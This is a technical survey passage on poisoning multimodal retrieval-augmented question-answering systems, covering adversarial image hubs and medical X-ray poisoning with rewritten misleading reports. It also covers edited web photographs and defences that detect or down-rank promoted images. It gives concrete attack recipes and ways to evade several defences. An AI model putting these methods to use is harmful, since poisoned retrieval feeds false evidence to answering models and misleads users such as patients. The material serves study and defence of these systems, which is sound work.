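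For a single known query, the most successful attack without access to the retrieval model's weights used no gradients. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the question and the desired answer and asked it for an image that the system would retrieve. These images ranked first every time on CLIP and GME and 60% of the time on ColPali. On GME, this at least matched the attack that used the weights. GPT-5's images ranked first 20% to 40% of the time.

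The researchers attribute this success to the words written in the images. Document retrievers have to read text, so a page that visibly repeats the question can rank high in any of them. *Vis-Poison* (2026) also reports that altered images work across different systems without perturbations fitted to a particular model. But an attacker has to know what to write. The generated images came first for only about 1% of queries when they had to serve five similar questions, and never when they had to serve all the queries.

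## 2025–2026: promoted images as evidence for question-answering systems

A vision language model can answer questions about a picture, but its training data limit the facts it can draw on. Multimodal retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds facts from a database of images, or of images paired with text. The system searches the database for the entries that best match the user's question and gives them to the model before it answers. Depending on the system, these entries may be pictures of document pages, photographs from the web, or X-rays with the radiologists' reports attached.

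### Promotion is half of the attack

An inserted image changes an answer only if the search returns it and the model then believes it:

P(wrong answer) = P(retrieved) × P(wrong answer | retrieved).

The answering model usually receives between one and five entries, so an image in sixth place has no effect on the answer, although a shopper might scroll down to it. The useful measure of promotion is therefore R@k, with k equal to the number of entries the model receives.

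Many papers report only the product of the two probabilities. *Spa-VLM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate above 80% with five image-text entries inserted into databases of 100,000 and 2 million entries. This overall rate doesn't show how often the search returned an inserted entry, or whether failures came from the search or the answering model.

In most of these attacks, the image gets the entry into the results, and the attached text contains the false claim. According to *Vis-Poison*, this makes the attacks less useful against systems that pass only the image to the answering model.

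### One question, a class of questions or all of them

The attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the questions. Yu and colleagues fit their entries to questions chosen in advance. *PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needs only one inserted entry for a target question. It also describes a second version that extends the effect to a whole class of questions, similar in aim to the concept-specific hubs in image search. The universal attack in *One Pic is All it Takes* targets every question, but it reached first place only on CLIP.

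Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that an attacker can rarely see future questions, and that attacks fitted to particular questions lose much of their effect on others. Their own attack uses no questions. It targets systems in which the query is a medical image, such as a new patient's chest X-ray. The system finds the most similar X-rays in its database and gives them and their reports to the answering model.

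### Cluster centres in place of unknown questions

Chest X-rays look much alike, so their vectors lie close together. This makes promotion difficult, because any new X-ray already has many close neighbours in the database. But it also means that a collection of old X-rays gives a good idea of where the next query will fall. Yang and colleagues use this as follows:

1. Compute the vectors of a reference collection, which contains the same kind of images as the database, and divide them into 40 clusters.
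2. In each cluster, average the vectors of the 50 images nearest the centre. This average, μ, is the target for that cluster.
3. Take the images closest to μ from a separate pool, run 10 steps of PGD on each, and keep the one that makes the best progress.
4. Run 500 further steps on that image with a budget of 16/255, then insert it into the database.

The objective is the same as for adversarial hubs, except that the target is a cluster centre instead of the average of a sample of queries.

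A single hub would probably do poorly here, as universal hubs did when the queries were photographs of birds. The earlier estimate for hubs helps explain why 40 targets work better than one. An image at the centre of a group has an average cosine of about √ρ with the group's images, where ρ is their average pairwise cosine. If ρ is 0.80 for a whole collection and 0.92 within a cluster, the image at the overall centre would score about 0.89 and the one at the cluster's centre about 0.96, so the second would have a better chance against a query's nearest neighbours.

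Centres of stored images can substitute for queries only if the queries lie in the same part of the vector space. They would be a poor choice for text-to-image search because models such as ImageBind place captions far from photographs.

### How often the altered X-rays appear

Yang and colleagues report exact retrieval rates for IU-XRay, a collection of chest X-rays with reports, searched with a CLIP model. The last column shows the highest rates expected from a random ranking, given that the inserted images made up less than 1% of the database.

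| Entries the model reads | Queries that return at least one of the 40 images | Under a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6% | below 1% |
| 3 | 60.7% | below 3% |
| 5 | 75.9% | below 5% |

These rates are for all 40 images combined. On average, each image ranked first for about 0.8% of the queries. In a case study of one image, the perturbation raised the share of queries that returned the image in the top five results from 0.01% to 5%.

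A random ranking is a weak baseline because the attacker starts from images that already lie near the cluster centres. A fairer baseline is the same 40 images before the perturbation. Yang and colleagues ran that test but measured answer accuracy, which was clearly higher with the unperturbed images. So the perturbation matters, but the test doesn't show how much of the 32.6% it accounts for.

Inserting more images raised the rate, which reached nearly 100% for the first five results when the inserted images made up 8% of the database. An outsider would have to place many X-rays to reach that share. Increasing the perturbation budget or the number of clusters also raised the rate at first, but further increases made little difference.

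The attacker in this study doesn't know the queries but knows a great deal about them. Yang and colleagues built each database from the training part of a dataset and took the queries from its test part, and the reference collection has the same distribution as the database. Adversarial hubs lost more than half of their first places when the sample queries came from another source. An attacker who has X-rays from one hospital and targets patients at another might face a similar loss, which these tests don't measure. Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker can collect suitable images by querying the system and keeping what it returns. That may work where the system shows users its sources.

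### Three retrievers, attacked one at a time

Yang and colleagues attacked three embedding models: CLIP, SigLIP and BGE-VL, which is trained for searches that combine images and text. They expect the strategy to transfer between systems because the clusters reflect what the images show rather than the features of one model. This is reasonable for the method, which an attacker can rerun on each new model, but the finished images may not transfer, since PGD fits every perturbation to one model's vectors. The paper reports no results for images made on one retriever and searched with another.

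The study does include an attack without the victim model's weights, but it relies on the victim's outputs instead of a surrogate. The attacker adds small random changes u₁ to u_m to the image and estimates the gradient from the resulting scores:

∇L ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ [ L(x + σuⱼ) − L(x − σuⱼ) ] / (2σ) · uⱼ.

Here L is the image's cosine similarity to the target μ, and σ sets the size of the trial changes. If a pair of trials shows that a change raises L, the estimate moves the image in that direction.

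Yang and colleagues found that this worked about as well as using the weights. For hubs aimed at captions, trial and error had been far less successful than the direct attack. One likely reason is that an X-ray chosen for its closeness to a cluster of X-rays starts near its target, while an ordinary photograph starts almost at right angles to the captions.

Each image took about 4.4 minutes to make, and all 40 took about three hours. The researchers used batches of 16. If that means 16 random changes per step, each image needed 16,000 calls to the embedding model, and all 40 needed 640,000. A hospital's question-answering system would not normally return similarity scores to outsiders, so this attacker probably needs a copy of the model or access to a public service that runs it.

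If the victim changed its embedding model after the attack, some of the inserted images might still rank high because they would still be typical X-rays. The number would depend mainly on how the unperturbed images rank, which the results above do not include.

### From a retrieved report to a wrong answer

In the second half of the attack, GPT-5 rewrites the report attached to each inserted image. Language models often correct blatant medical errors, so the rewritten reports contain plausible misjudgements, such as the wrong severity or a different disease that looks similar on an X-ray. Promoting the images did little harm by itself. When the altered images kept their original reports, the answers recovered, even though the images still appeared in the results.

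The table shows scores on yes/no questions about IU-XRay images, with CLIP as the retriever and one retrieved entry per question. Guessing gives a score of 0, and a perfect score is 100. The clean scores are averages over several retrievers.

| Answering model | No attack | Under attack, all questions | Only questions that returned an altered entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.6 | 77.9 | 61.5 |
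| GPT-5 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 87.4 |

The two halves of the attack fit together roughly as the formula at the start suggests. An altered entry came first for 32.6% of queries. If those questions scored 61.5 and the rest kept the clean score, GPT-4o's overall score would be

0.326 × 61.5 + 0.674 × 89.6 ≈ 80.4,

which is close to the reported 77.9. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 91.8, against a reported 92.0. GPT-5 was much harder to mislead, although the search presumably returned the same altered entries to both models. Someone who looked only at GPT-5's overall score might conclude that the promotion had failed.

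Across all models and tasks, the attack lowered performance by 8.78% on average. With SigLIP as the retriever, it lowered GPT-4o's score on the same yes/no questions from 95.9 to 89.1, a smaller drop than with CLIP. This drop reflects both halves of the attack, so it is unclear which half weakened.

Yang and colleagues also asked two PhD candidates in medicine to find the rewritten reports among 200 texts. Their average F1 score, which is 1 when an annotator flags every rewritten report and nothing else, was 0.09 when the set contained two rewritten reports and 0.49 when it contained 20. The test covered only the text, so the claim that the altered X-rays look normal to a clinician rests on the perturbation budget and example images.

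### Editing what the photograph shows

The attacker in *Vis-Poison* instead picks a photograph that already answers a known question and edits the detail that the answer depends on. For the question of how many toes a rooster has, the attacker would alter the foot in a picture of a rooster. The image then contains the false claim, so the attack needs no attached text. The attacker adds no perturbation fitted to a model and sets no limit on how much a pixel value can change.

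The researchers automated this with two models. Gemma 4 31B is given the question, the wrong answer and the photograph, and writes an editing instruction, which the image editor FLUX.2 carries out. Gemma then checks whether the new picture supports the wrong answer. A single attempt produced an acceptable picture for 73% of about 6,000 questions from WebQA, a collection of questions that people can answer from web images. All the attack's success rates are for pictures that passed this check.

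The attacker has no access to the search system. The researchers tested 1,260 of the pictures in galleries of ordinary photographs from MS COCO and Flickr30k, and counted how often each one ranked first for its own question. The next table shows the results for three embedding models that place images and texts in a shared vector space.

| Embedding model | COCO, 1,000 images | COCO, 10,000 | COCO, 30,000 | Flickr30k, 30,000 |
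|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 88.7% | 74.6% | 66.8% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP | 92.6% | 82.1% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 94.6% | 88.6% | 84.1% | 87.7% |

The same pictures also worked in search systems that have a model write a caption for each image and then compare the question with the captions. In the 30,000-image COCO gallery, the edited picture came first for 57.2% to 79.8% of questions, depending on the captioning model. A hub computed for CLIP would have no obvious advantage here, because the ranking uses the caption's vector and the perturbation was never fitted to the captioning model.

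When the researchers gave the edited picture directly to six answering models, the models gave the attacker's intended wrong answer in 69.8% of cases on average. Multiplying this by the 66.8% search success rate on CLIP with the larger COCO gallery gives about 47%. The full attack's lowest success rates in that gallery across the shared-space retrievers were 46% to 49%, depending on the answering model. The attack's failures on CLIP thus came about equally from the search and answering steps, while most failures on Qwen3-VL-Embedding came from the answering step. Colour edits misled the models most often, and changes to the layout or number of objects did so least often.

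### Why relevance transfers and pixel noise may not

Developers train embedding models to place photographs of roosters near questions about roosters, because the models would be useless for search otherwise. An attacker can therefore rely on this without knowing which model the system uses. A PGD perturbation, however, relies on how one model's weights respond to tiny pixel changes, and nothing in training makes another model respond the same way. Adversarial hubs fitted to three models came first for only 0.1% to 0.2% of captions on other models with image encoders not used in the fitting.

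That contrast overstates the difference between the methods, because a hub has to rank first for thousands of captions on unrelated subjects, while each edited photograph only has to rank first for one question that the attacker knows. The page images in *One Pic is All it Takes* are a closer comparison when they target a single known question. Perturbations made using other models again failed to transfer, and those pages never reached the first five results, but pages that a generative model had written for the question often came first.

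*Vis-Poison* explains its retrieval results by how little the edits move the image's vector. In a sample of 180 pairs, the cosine distance between the original and the edited picture, which is 1 minus their cosine, was below 0.2 for 98.9% of pairs in the shared vector space. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. For a query vector q and image vectors v and v′, all of length 1, the edit can change the score by as much as

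|q · v′ − q · v| ≤ ‖v′ − v‖ = √(2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

The average cosine between a caption and its own photograph in ImageBind was only 0.311, so a change of 0.63 could disrupt any ranking. The edited pictures still kept their ranks because the edits mostly moved the vectors in directions that have little to do with the question, as when an edit changes a rooster's foot but leaves the rooster in the picture.

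The edited photographs may also rank higher on better embedding models, unlike hubs, which in the bird experiments ranked first more often on models that were poor at recognising birds. The edited photographs did best on Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the newest of the three models. A better model should be more likely to put the most relevant photograph first, whether or not someone has edited it. This explanation is a guess, because the paper gives no ranks for the original photographs.

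### Promotion limited to the right question

Without those ranks, the figures also can't establish whether the edit raised the photograph's rank. The attacker starts with a photograph that probably already ranked high for the question and tries to keep it there, whereas CA+ and the adversarial hubs raise images that start in the middle of the ranking.

The galleries made this easier. One WebQA question is whether a male blue-chinned sapphire's beak is thicker than its eye is wide, and few of the everyday photographs in COCO show anything close to that hummingbird. A database built from an encyclopedia might hold several pictures of the species, including the unedited original, which would score about the same as the edited version, so either could come first. The test would be much harder if the gallery included the originals and other pictures of the same subjects.

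*Vis-Poison* tests each picture only on the question it was made for. The system would probably retrieve an edited picture of a rooster for other questions about roosters, but the altered foot would rarely change those answers. To mislead users on 1,000 unrelated questions, the attacker would need about 1,000 pictures and would have to guess the questions first. Yang and colleagues reached about a third of all queries on IU-XRay with 40 images, but they used the victim's own embedding model to make those images.

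## 2024–2026: defences that detect or down-rank promoted images

Robust training, the first defence against promoted images, changes the embedding model and makes ordinary searches noticeably worse. Since 2024, researchers have mostly left the model unchanged and looked for signs of promotion in the search results. A universal hub is easy to spot because it ranks high in thousands of unrelated searches. An operator can run a large set of typical queries, find the images that appear too often, and remove them or lower their scores. Promotion is harder to detect when a seller targets fewer searches.

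### Rescaling scores with a bank of queries

Query-bank normalisation dates from 2021 and was a correction for natural hubs. It works as follows:

1. Collect a bank of typical user queries and run each one on the gallery.
2. List the images that reach the top results for at least one bank query. This list is the activation set.
3. For each gallery image j, store its cosines p₁ to p_K with the K bank queries closest to it.
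4. When a user searches, find the image with the highest cosine. If it is not in the activation set, leave the ranking alone. If it is, rank the images by a rescaled score:

η(j) = exp(β sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(β pᵢ).

Here sⱼ is the image's cosine with the user's query, and β controls the strength of the correction. If an image's K stored cosines all equal p, the score becomes exp(β(s − p)) / K. An image therefore ranks high only if it is close to this query compared with the bank queries it matches best. The cosines in this example are invented:

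| Image | Cosine with the user's query (s) | Cosine with its closest bank queries (p) | s − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right photograph | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Universal hub | 0.39 | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| Hub for the query's subject | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Under plain cosine similarity, both hubs rank above the photograph. After rescaling, the universal hub ranks below the photograph, but the hub for one subject still ranks first.

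Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the correction on ImageBind with the MS COCO captions:

| Hub | Captions | R@1 without correction | R@1 with correction | R@10 without correction | R@10 with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Word-based | Own subject | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Word-based | Other | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
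| Cluster-based | Own subject | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Cluster-based | Other | 8.6% | 0.1% | 18.4% | 7.6% |

The correction also raised the system's R@1 on ordinary searches, from 48.4% to 49.9% without any hub in the gallery and from 10.9% to 49.7% with a universal hub.

The universal hub still appeared in the first ten results for about 3,000 of the 25,000 captions. Step 4 probably explains most of these appearances. Without the correction, the hub ranked second to fifth for 13% of captions. If the photograph in first place was outside the activation set, the system kept the plain ranking, and the hub stayed just below that photograph.

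Zhang and colleagues say the concept-specific hubs survived the correction because the targeted queries differed from the typical ones in the bank. The cluster-based hub almost vanished from first place in unrelated searches, so the correction did treat it as a hub. It kept its place in searches on its own subject, presumably because few bank queries were as close to it as the targeted captions were. The correction therefore made this hub harder to notice without removing it from the searches the seller wanted. A bank with many queries on every subject should work better, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that a representative bank might need millions or billions of queries.

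### What a changing gallery costs

These results assume the operator recomputes the activation set and the stored cosines after every change to the gallery. Zhang and colleagues consider this too much computation for a large, constantly changing collection. If the operator updates less often, a new hub is missing from the activation set until the next update, so searches where it ranks first keep their uncorrected ranking.

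Less computation may be needed than this suggests when the only change is one new image. The operator then only has to compute the image's cosine similarity with each bank query and compare it with the stored scores of that query's current top results. The amount of computation grows with the size of the bank, not the gallery.

A variant that keeps only the bank queries nearest to the gallery images runs more than 100 times as fast. Although the attacker had not tried to evade the correction, the same universal hubs still ranked first for about 825 captions (R@1 of 3.3%), eight times as many as the strongest natural hub, and in the top ten for over 11,000 (R@10 of 45.2%).

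Corrections for natural hubs have had mixed results in text search too. Li and colleagues tried three on databases where inserted vectors had taken 53% to 77% of the top-ten places:

| Correction | Top-ten places held by inserted vectors | System's own R@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Centring, then scaling to length 1 (CL2) | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub, which computes new vectors with fewer hubs | 1–47% | 5–11% |

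Z-score normalisation seems to have helped the attacker, and noHub made the search useless. CL2 stopped most of the attack but lost a quarter to two-fifths of the correct results.

### Blurring and compressing the pictures

An operator can also try to destroy the perturbation by altering each picture slightly before computing its vector. Zhang and colleagues tested JPEG compression, blur, colour changes, flips and small geometric distortions. These transformations lowered the systems' R@1 on clean data by 14.1% on average, whereas query-bank normalisation had raised it.

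An attacker who expects the transformations can include them in the optimisation:

maximise E_t [ cos(f(t(x + δ)), c) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here t is a randomly chosen transformation, E_t is the average over these transformations, and c is the centre of the sample queries. PGD must then find a perturbation that still works after blurring or compression. Hubs made with the same transformations had an R@1 of 24.6% on ImageBind, compared with 85.1% for ordinary hubs in an undefended system. Such a hub still comes first for about 6,150 captions, 60 times as many as the strongest natural hub.

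The earlier test on short videos, in which re-encoding stopped almost all of a pixel attack, may therefore overstate how much protection re-encoding gives. An attacker who knows roughly how a platform processes uploads can simulate that processing.

### Scanning a gallery for hubs

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, present an open-source scanner, developed mainly at Cisco, that leaves the ranking alone and gives the operator a list of suspicious items. It runs thousands of queries, finds the 20 nearest items for each, and computes a hub rate hᵢ for every item i, in which high places and close matches count for more. The main signal is how far this rate lies above the median:

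zᵢ = (hᵢ − median(h)) / MAD(h).

MAD is the median distance of the rates from their median. The scanner uses it instead of the standard deviation because a few strong hubs would inflate the standard deviation and so look less unusual.

A second signal measures how widely an item's appearances spread over different subjects. The scanner divides the queries into C clusters and computes the share p_c of the item's appearances that falls in each:

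spread = −Σ_c p_c log p_c / log C.

The score is 0 if all appearances are in one cluster and 1 if they are evenly spread across clusters. Universal hubs scored 0.92, and hubs for one subject scored 0.06.

The scanner also checks for near-duplicates, for items returned mostly for queries of another type (such as images returned for text), and for items that still appear in the same results after it adds a little noise to the queries. The last signal is confusing because the scanner treats stable items as more suspicious. Habler and colleagues nevertheless recommend this signal for catching hubs that proved unstable, with up to 68% of their appearances changing under noise.

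They tested the scanner on three collections of about 5,000 items each: food photographs, MS COCO, and financial texts. The two image collections each contained ten hubs. An operator who checked 0.2% of the gallery by hand, or about ten items, would have found nine of the ten hubs, and one who checked 0.4%, or 20 items, would have found them all. The paper also claims 100% recall when only 0.1% is checked, but this was possible only for the financial texts, which contained five hubs. In the image collections, 0.1% allows five or six alerts for ten hubs.

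No one altered a picture in these tests. Habler and colleagues optimised each hub directly as a vector h of length 1:

maximise Σ_q cos(h, q), subject to ‖h‖ = 1.

Such a vector can sit exactly at the centre of the sample queries, while a perturbed picture gets only part of the way there. A picture that comes first in 85% of searches should still stand out, but these tests don't show how much less successful a picture would have to be to escape detection. Habler and colleagues also left testing against attackers who know about the scanner to future work.

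The researchers placed ten hubs targeting one subject in a gallery with 15 harmless universal hubs. When the scanner was limited to ten alerts, all ten were for harmless hubs, so it found none of the targeted ones. It found all ten targeted hubs when the researchers ran it only on queries from that subject. A shop would not know which subject to check, and checking 1,000 subjects with ten alerts each would mean inspecting up to 10,000 pictures.

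To estimate false alarms, the researchers scanned a million web passages with no planted hubs. The highest-scoring 0.1% all stayed below 10, whereas the planted hubs in the earlier tests scored between 13 and 17. The gap is encouraging, but the scores come from different collections and embedding models, so a shop would have to plant hubs in its own gallery to find out where to set the limit.

### Probing with the wrong queries

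The choice of queries can matter more than how the operator counts the results, as Li and colleagues showed in April 2026 with a detector for their Black-Hole Attack. The attack inserts vectors near the centres of clusters. The detector samples about 0.1% of the vectors in each cluster of the database as probe queries and counts how often each stored vector appears in the results. It removes any vector whose count is more than twice the median, which excludes vectors that never appear.

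The researchers tested it against two attackers. One had exported the database and computed the centres from its stored vectors. The other, described earlier, had only public questions and the victim's embedding model. The table shows the share of top-ten places that the inserted vectors held on three text datasets.

| Dataset | Stored vectors: before | Stored vectors: after detection | Public questions: before | Public questions: after detection |
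|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 7.1% | 93.4% | 91.9% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% | 1.5% | 39.0% | 17.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% | 1.6% | 81.5% | 68.1% |

The detector worked very well against the attacker who knew the database but largely failed against the one who didn't. The second attacker had placed vectors in the region where question vectors lie. The detector's probes were stored passages, which rarely reach that region, so the inserted vectors got few hits. Another filter, which flags vectors close to the database's own cluster centres, had the same weakness, catching 98.3% of the first attacker's vectors and 13.5% of the second's.

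This problem should be worse in text-to-image search, where captions lie far from photographs. In Habler and colleagues' tests, the scanner drew half its queries from the stored items and half from the centres of their clusters. Such queries could easily miss a picture that ranks high only for typed text. The scanner also accepts real user queries, which an operator can take from a search log that outsiders lack. Query-bank normalisation, which uses real queries, removed the universal hubs from first place. That suggests logged queries would also improve Li and colleagues' detector, although the two sets of tests differ too much to prove it.

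Some filters work only against an attacker who inserts many vectors. One filter divides each query's top ten results into two groups and flags the denser group. It caught 58% to 74% of the inserted vectors, but it doesn't work against a single promoted image, which forms no dense group among nine ordinary results.

Li and colleagues point out that recomputing the whole database with a new embedding model removes the inserted vectors but takes a lot of computation. A promoted photograph would stay in the gallery, but it would remain a hub only if its perturbation transferred to the new model.

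### Why a check at admission can miss a coordinated attack

Scans happen after an image has entered the gallery, so a hub can collect views until the next scan. A check at upload would avoid that delay. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, argued in August that no such check can stop an attacker who inserts several documents together. The first check they attacked was one they had proposed in earlier work.

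Their gate keeps a list of n sentinel queries and counts how many of them would return the new document in their top ten. It admits document d if

h(d) = (number of sentinels that return d) / n < θ,

where θ is set so that the gate rejects 1% of harmless documents. The main test used 5,570 sentinels and a database of 100,000 texts.

A universal hub fails this check, so the attacker picks one target query and inserts ten documents around it. Each has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the target, where 0.68 is enough to reach the top ten, and few sentinels return any of them. They passed the check and took almost all of the top ten results. When the researchers added checks for groups of similar documents, the attacker spread the documents out slightly and still held 4.5 of the ten places on average.

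Pathak and Sharma then gave a general bound. Let A be the distribution of batches that the attacker uploads, and B the distribution of honest batches of the same size. For any check that uses only the vectors in the batch and the sentinels,

share of attacks caught − share of honest batches flagged ≤ TV(A, B).

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest possible difference between an event's probability under A and under B. The bound follows because "the check flags this batch" is one such event. If TV is 0.03, a check that flags 1% of honest batches can catch at most 4% of attacks.

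The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the total variation distance (TV) between attack batches and honest batches being small. To measure this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart. It separated the attack perfectly from real uploads, including uploads on niche subjects. It did no better than chance only when the researchers moved honest batches to the regions of the vector space where the attack has to operate. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on a stream that included these moved batches, it caught 4.2% of attacks. The result is therefore strongest for a database that receives honest uploads in those regions. The failure of one classifier also doesn't prove that every other check would fail.

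Their alternative is to wait until people have searched, then flag any group of recent documents that almost no query except the target retrieves, because legitimate new documents should turn up in a range of searches. This caught all the attacks on 300 targets at a 1% false-alarm rate. Pathak and Sharma note that an attacker could evade it by waiting until the documents are no longer recent, or by sending fake searches to simulate demand for them.

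### One image instead of ten documents

The bound also applies to a batch of one image, but its implications depend on how many searches the image is meant to reach. On ImageBind, the strongest natural hub ranked first for only 0.4% of the MS COCO captions. If the sentinels resembled those captions, a gate that rejected any image ranking first for more than 1% of sentinels would stop nearly every universal hub and no ordinary photographs. TV would then be close to 1, so the bound would not prevent detection. The gate would also stop the cluster-based hubs, which ranked first for 8.6% of captions outside their subject.

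Word-based hubs are harder to catch. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, a hub for a word found in 250 captions would rank first for about 120 captions, or 0.5% of the total, barely more than the strongest natural hub.

A single image is enough to target one known query. Pathak and Sharma tested single documents with the same embedding as the target query, and the gate admitted them for 50.6% of targets, and for 89.9% in a second database of general web text. Most of the rest passed after a small shift that kept a cosine similarity of 0.986 with the target. The attacker needs ten documents only to fill the whole first page of results, and a seller is usually content with one place on it.

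In their main tests, however, the researchers assumed that the attacker could choose the vectors freely, which fits images poorly. Text written to repeat the question comes close to that freedom, but a seller who must keep changes to an image within a perturbation budget has much less.

The bound also covers only checks that use vectors and sentinels. A shop can inspect the pixels for signs of tampering, as the filter by Yin and colleagues does for recommender systems. It could also compute each upload's vector with a second, private encoder and check whether the picture still ranks high for the same queries. Hubs rarely come first on unfamiliar encoders, so a large disagreement between the two rankings would be suspicious. This idea is untested, and ordinary pictures would sometimes cause disagreements too.

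The check that waits for searches is also poorly suited to detecting a universal hub, because it flags new material that appears in an unusually narrow range of searches, while a hub appears in searches of every kind. An operator would need to watch for both patterns.

### Adapting the retriever with learned prompts

*DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes how the embedding model responds to altered images without retraining its weights. It is meant to protect question-answering systems whose databases contain pairs of images and texts. The method inserts a few learned vectors, called soft prompts, into each layer of CLIP's image and text networks, with more in later layers. These vectors add less than 1% to the model's parameters.

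Training resembles the robust training of 2020 and 2021. At each training step, an attacker chooses a misleading text and runs 20 PGD iterations on an image to bring the pair close to a query. The defence then adjusts the prompts so the genuine entry ranks above the altered one. Another loss term keeps the vectors of clean queries and entries near their original positions.

The researchers trained the prompts against one attack, which targets a class of questions, and also tested them against two others. The table shows how often an altered entry came first. RoCLIP is an older defence that compares images with their texts. The last column compares the relevance of the first three results with that of the original model's first three, using the original model to measure relevance.

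| Attack and dataset | No defence | RoCLIP | DSPrompt | Relevance kept by DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of questions, Places365 | 82.3% | 25.8% | 6.7% | 98.8% |
| Class of questions, ImageNet | 71.4% | 57.6% | 4.4% | 99.2% |
| All questions, WebQA (not in training) | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.3% | 69.5% |
| One question, InfoSeek (not in training) | 100% | 83.0% | 18.0% | 92.9% |

The attack on all questions is the closest to a universal hub. It starts from random noise, has no perturbation budget, and optimises one shared image for a set of queries. DSPrompt almost eliminated it, but ordinary retrieval also worsened most in this setting, scoring 69.5%. That is a serious loss because even unrelated entries usually have some similarity to a query and so count towards the total.

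The defence also requires the shop to recompute its gallery once with the new prompts, and in one test it raised the average time to answer a question from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds.

A larger doubt is that Liu and colleagues used test entries made under the original attacks' settings, so the perturbations were not fitted to the finished, defended encoder. These were therefore transferred attacks, which were much weaker than direct ones against a defended network in the 2020 digit experiments. A seller who obtained the trained prompts could run PGD through them and might do considerably better than the 0.3% to 18% in the table.
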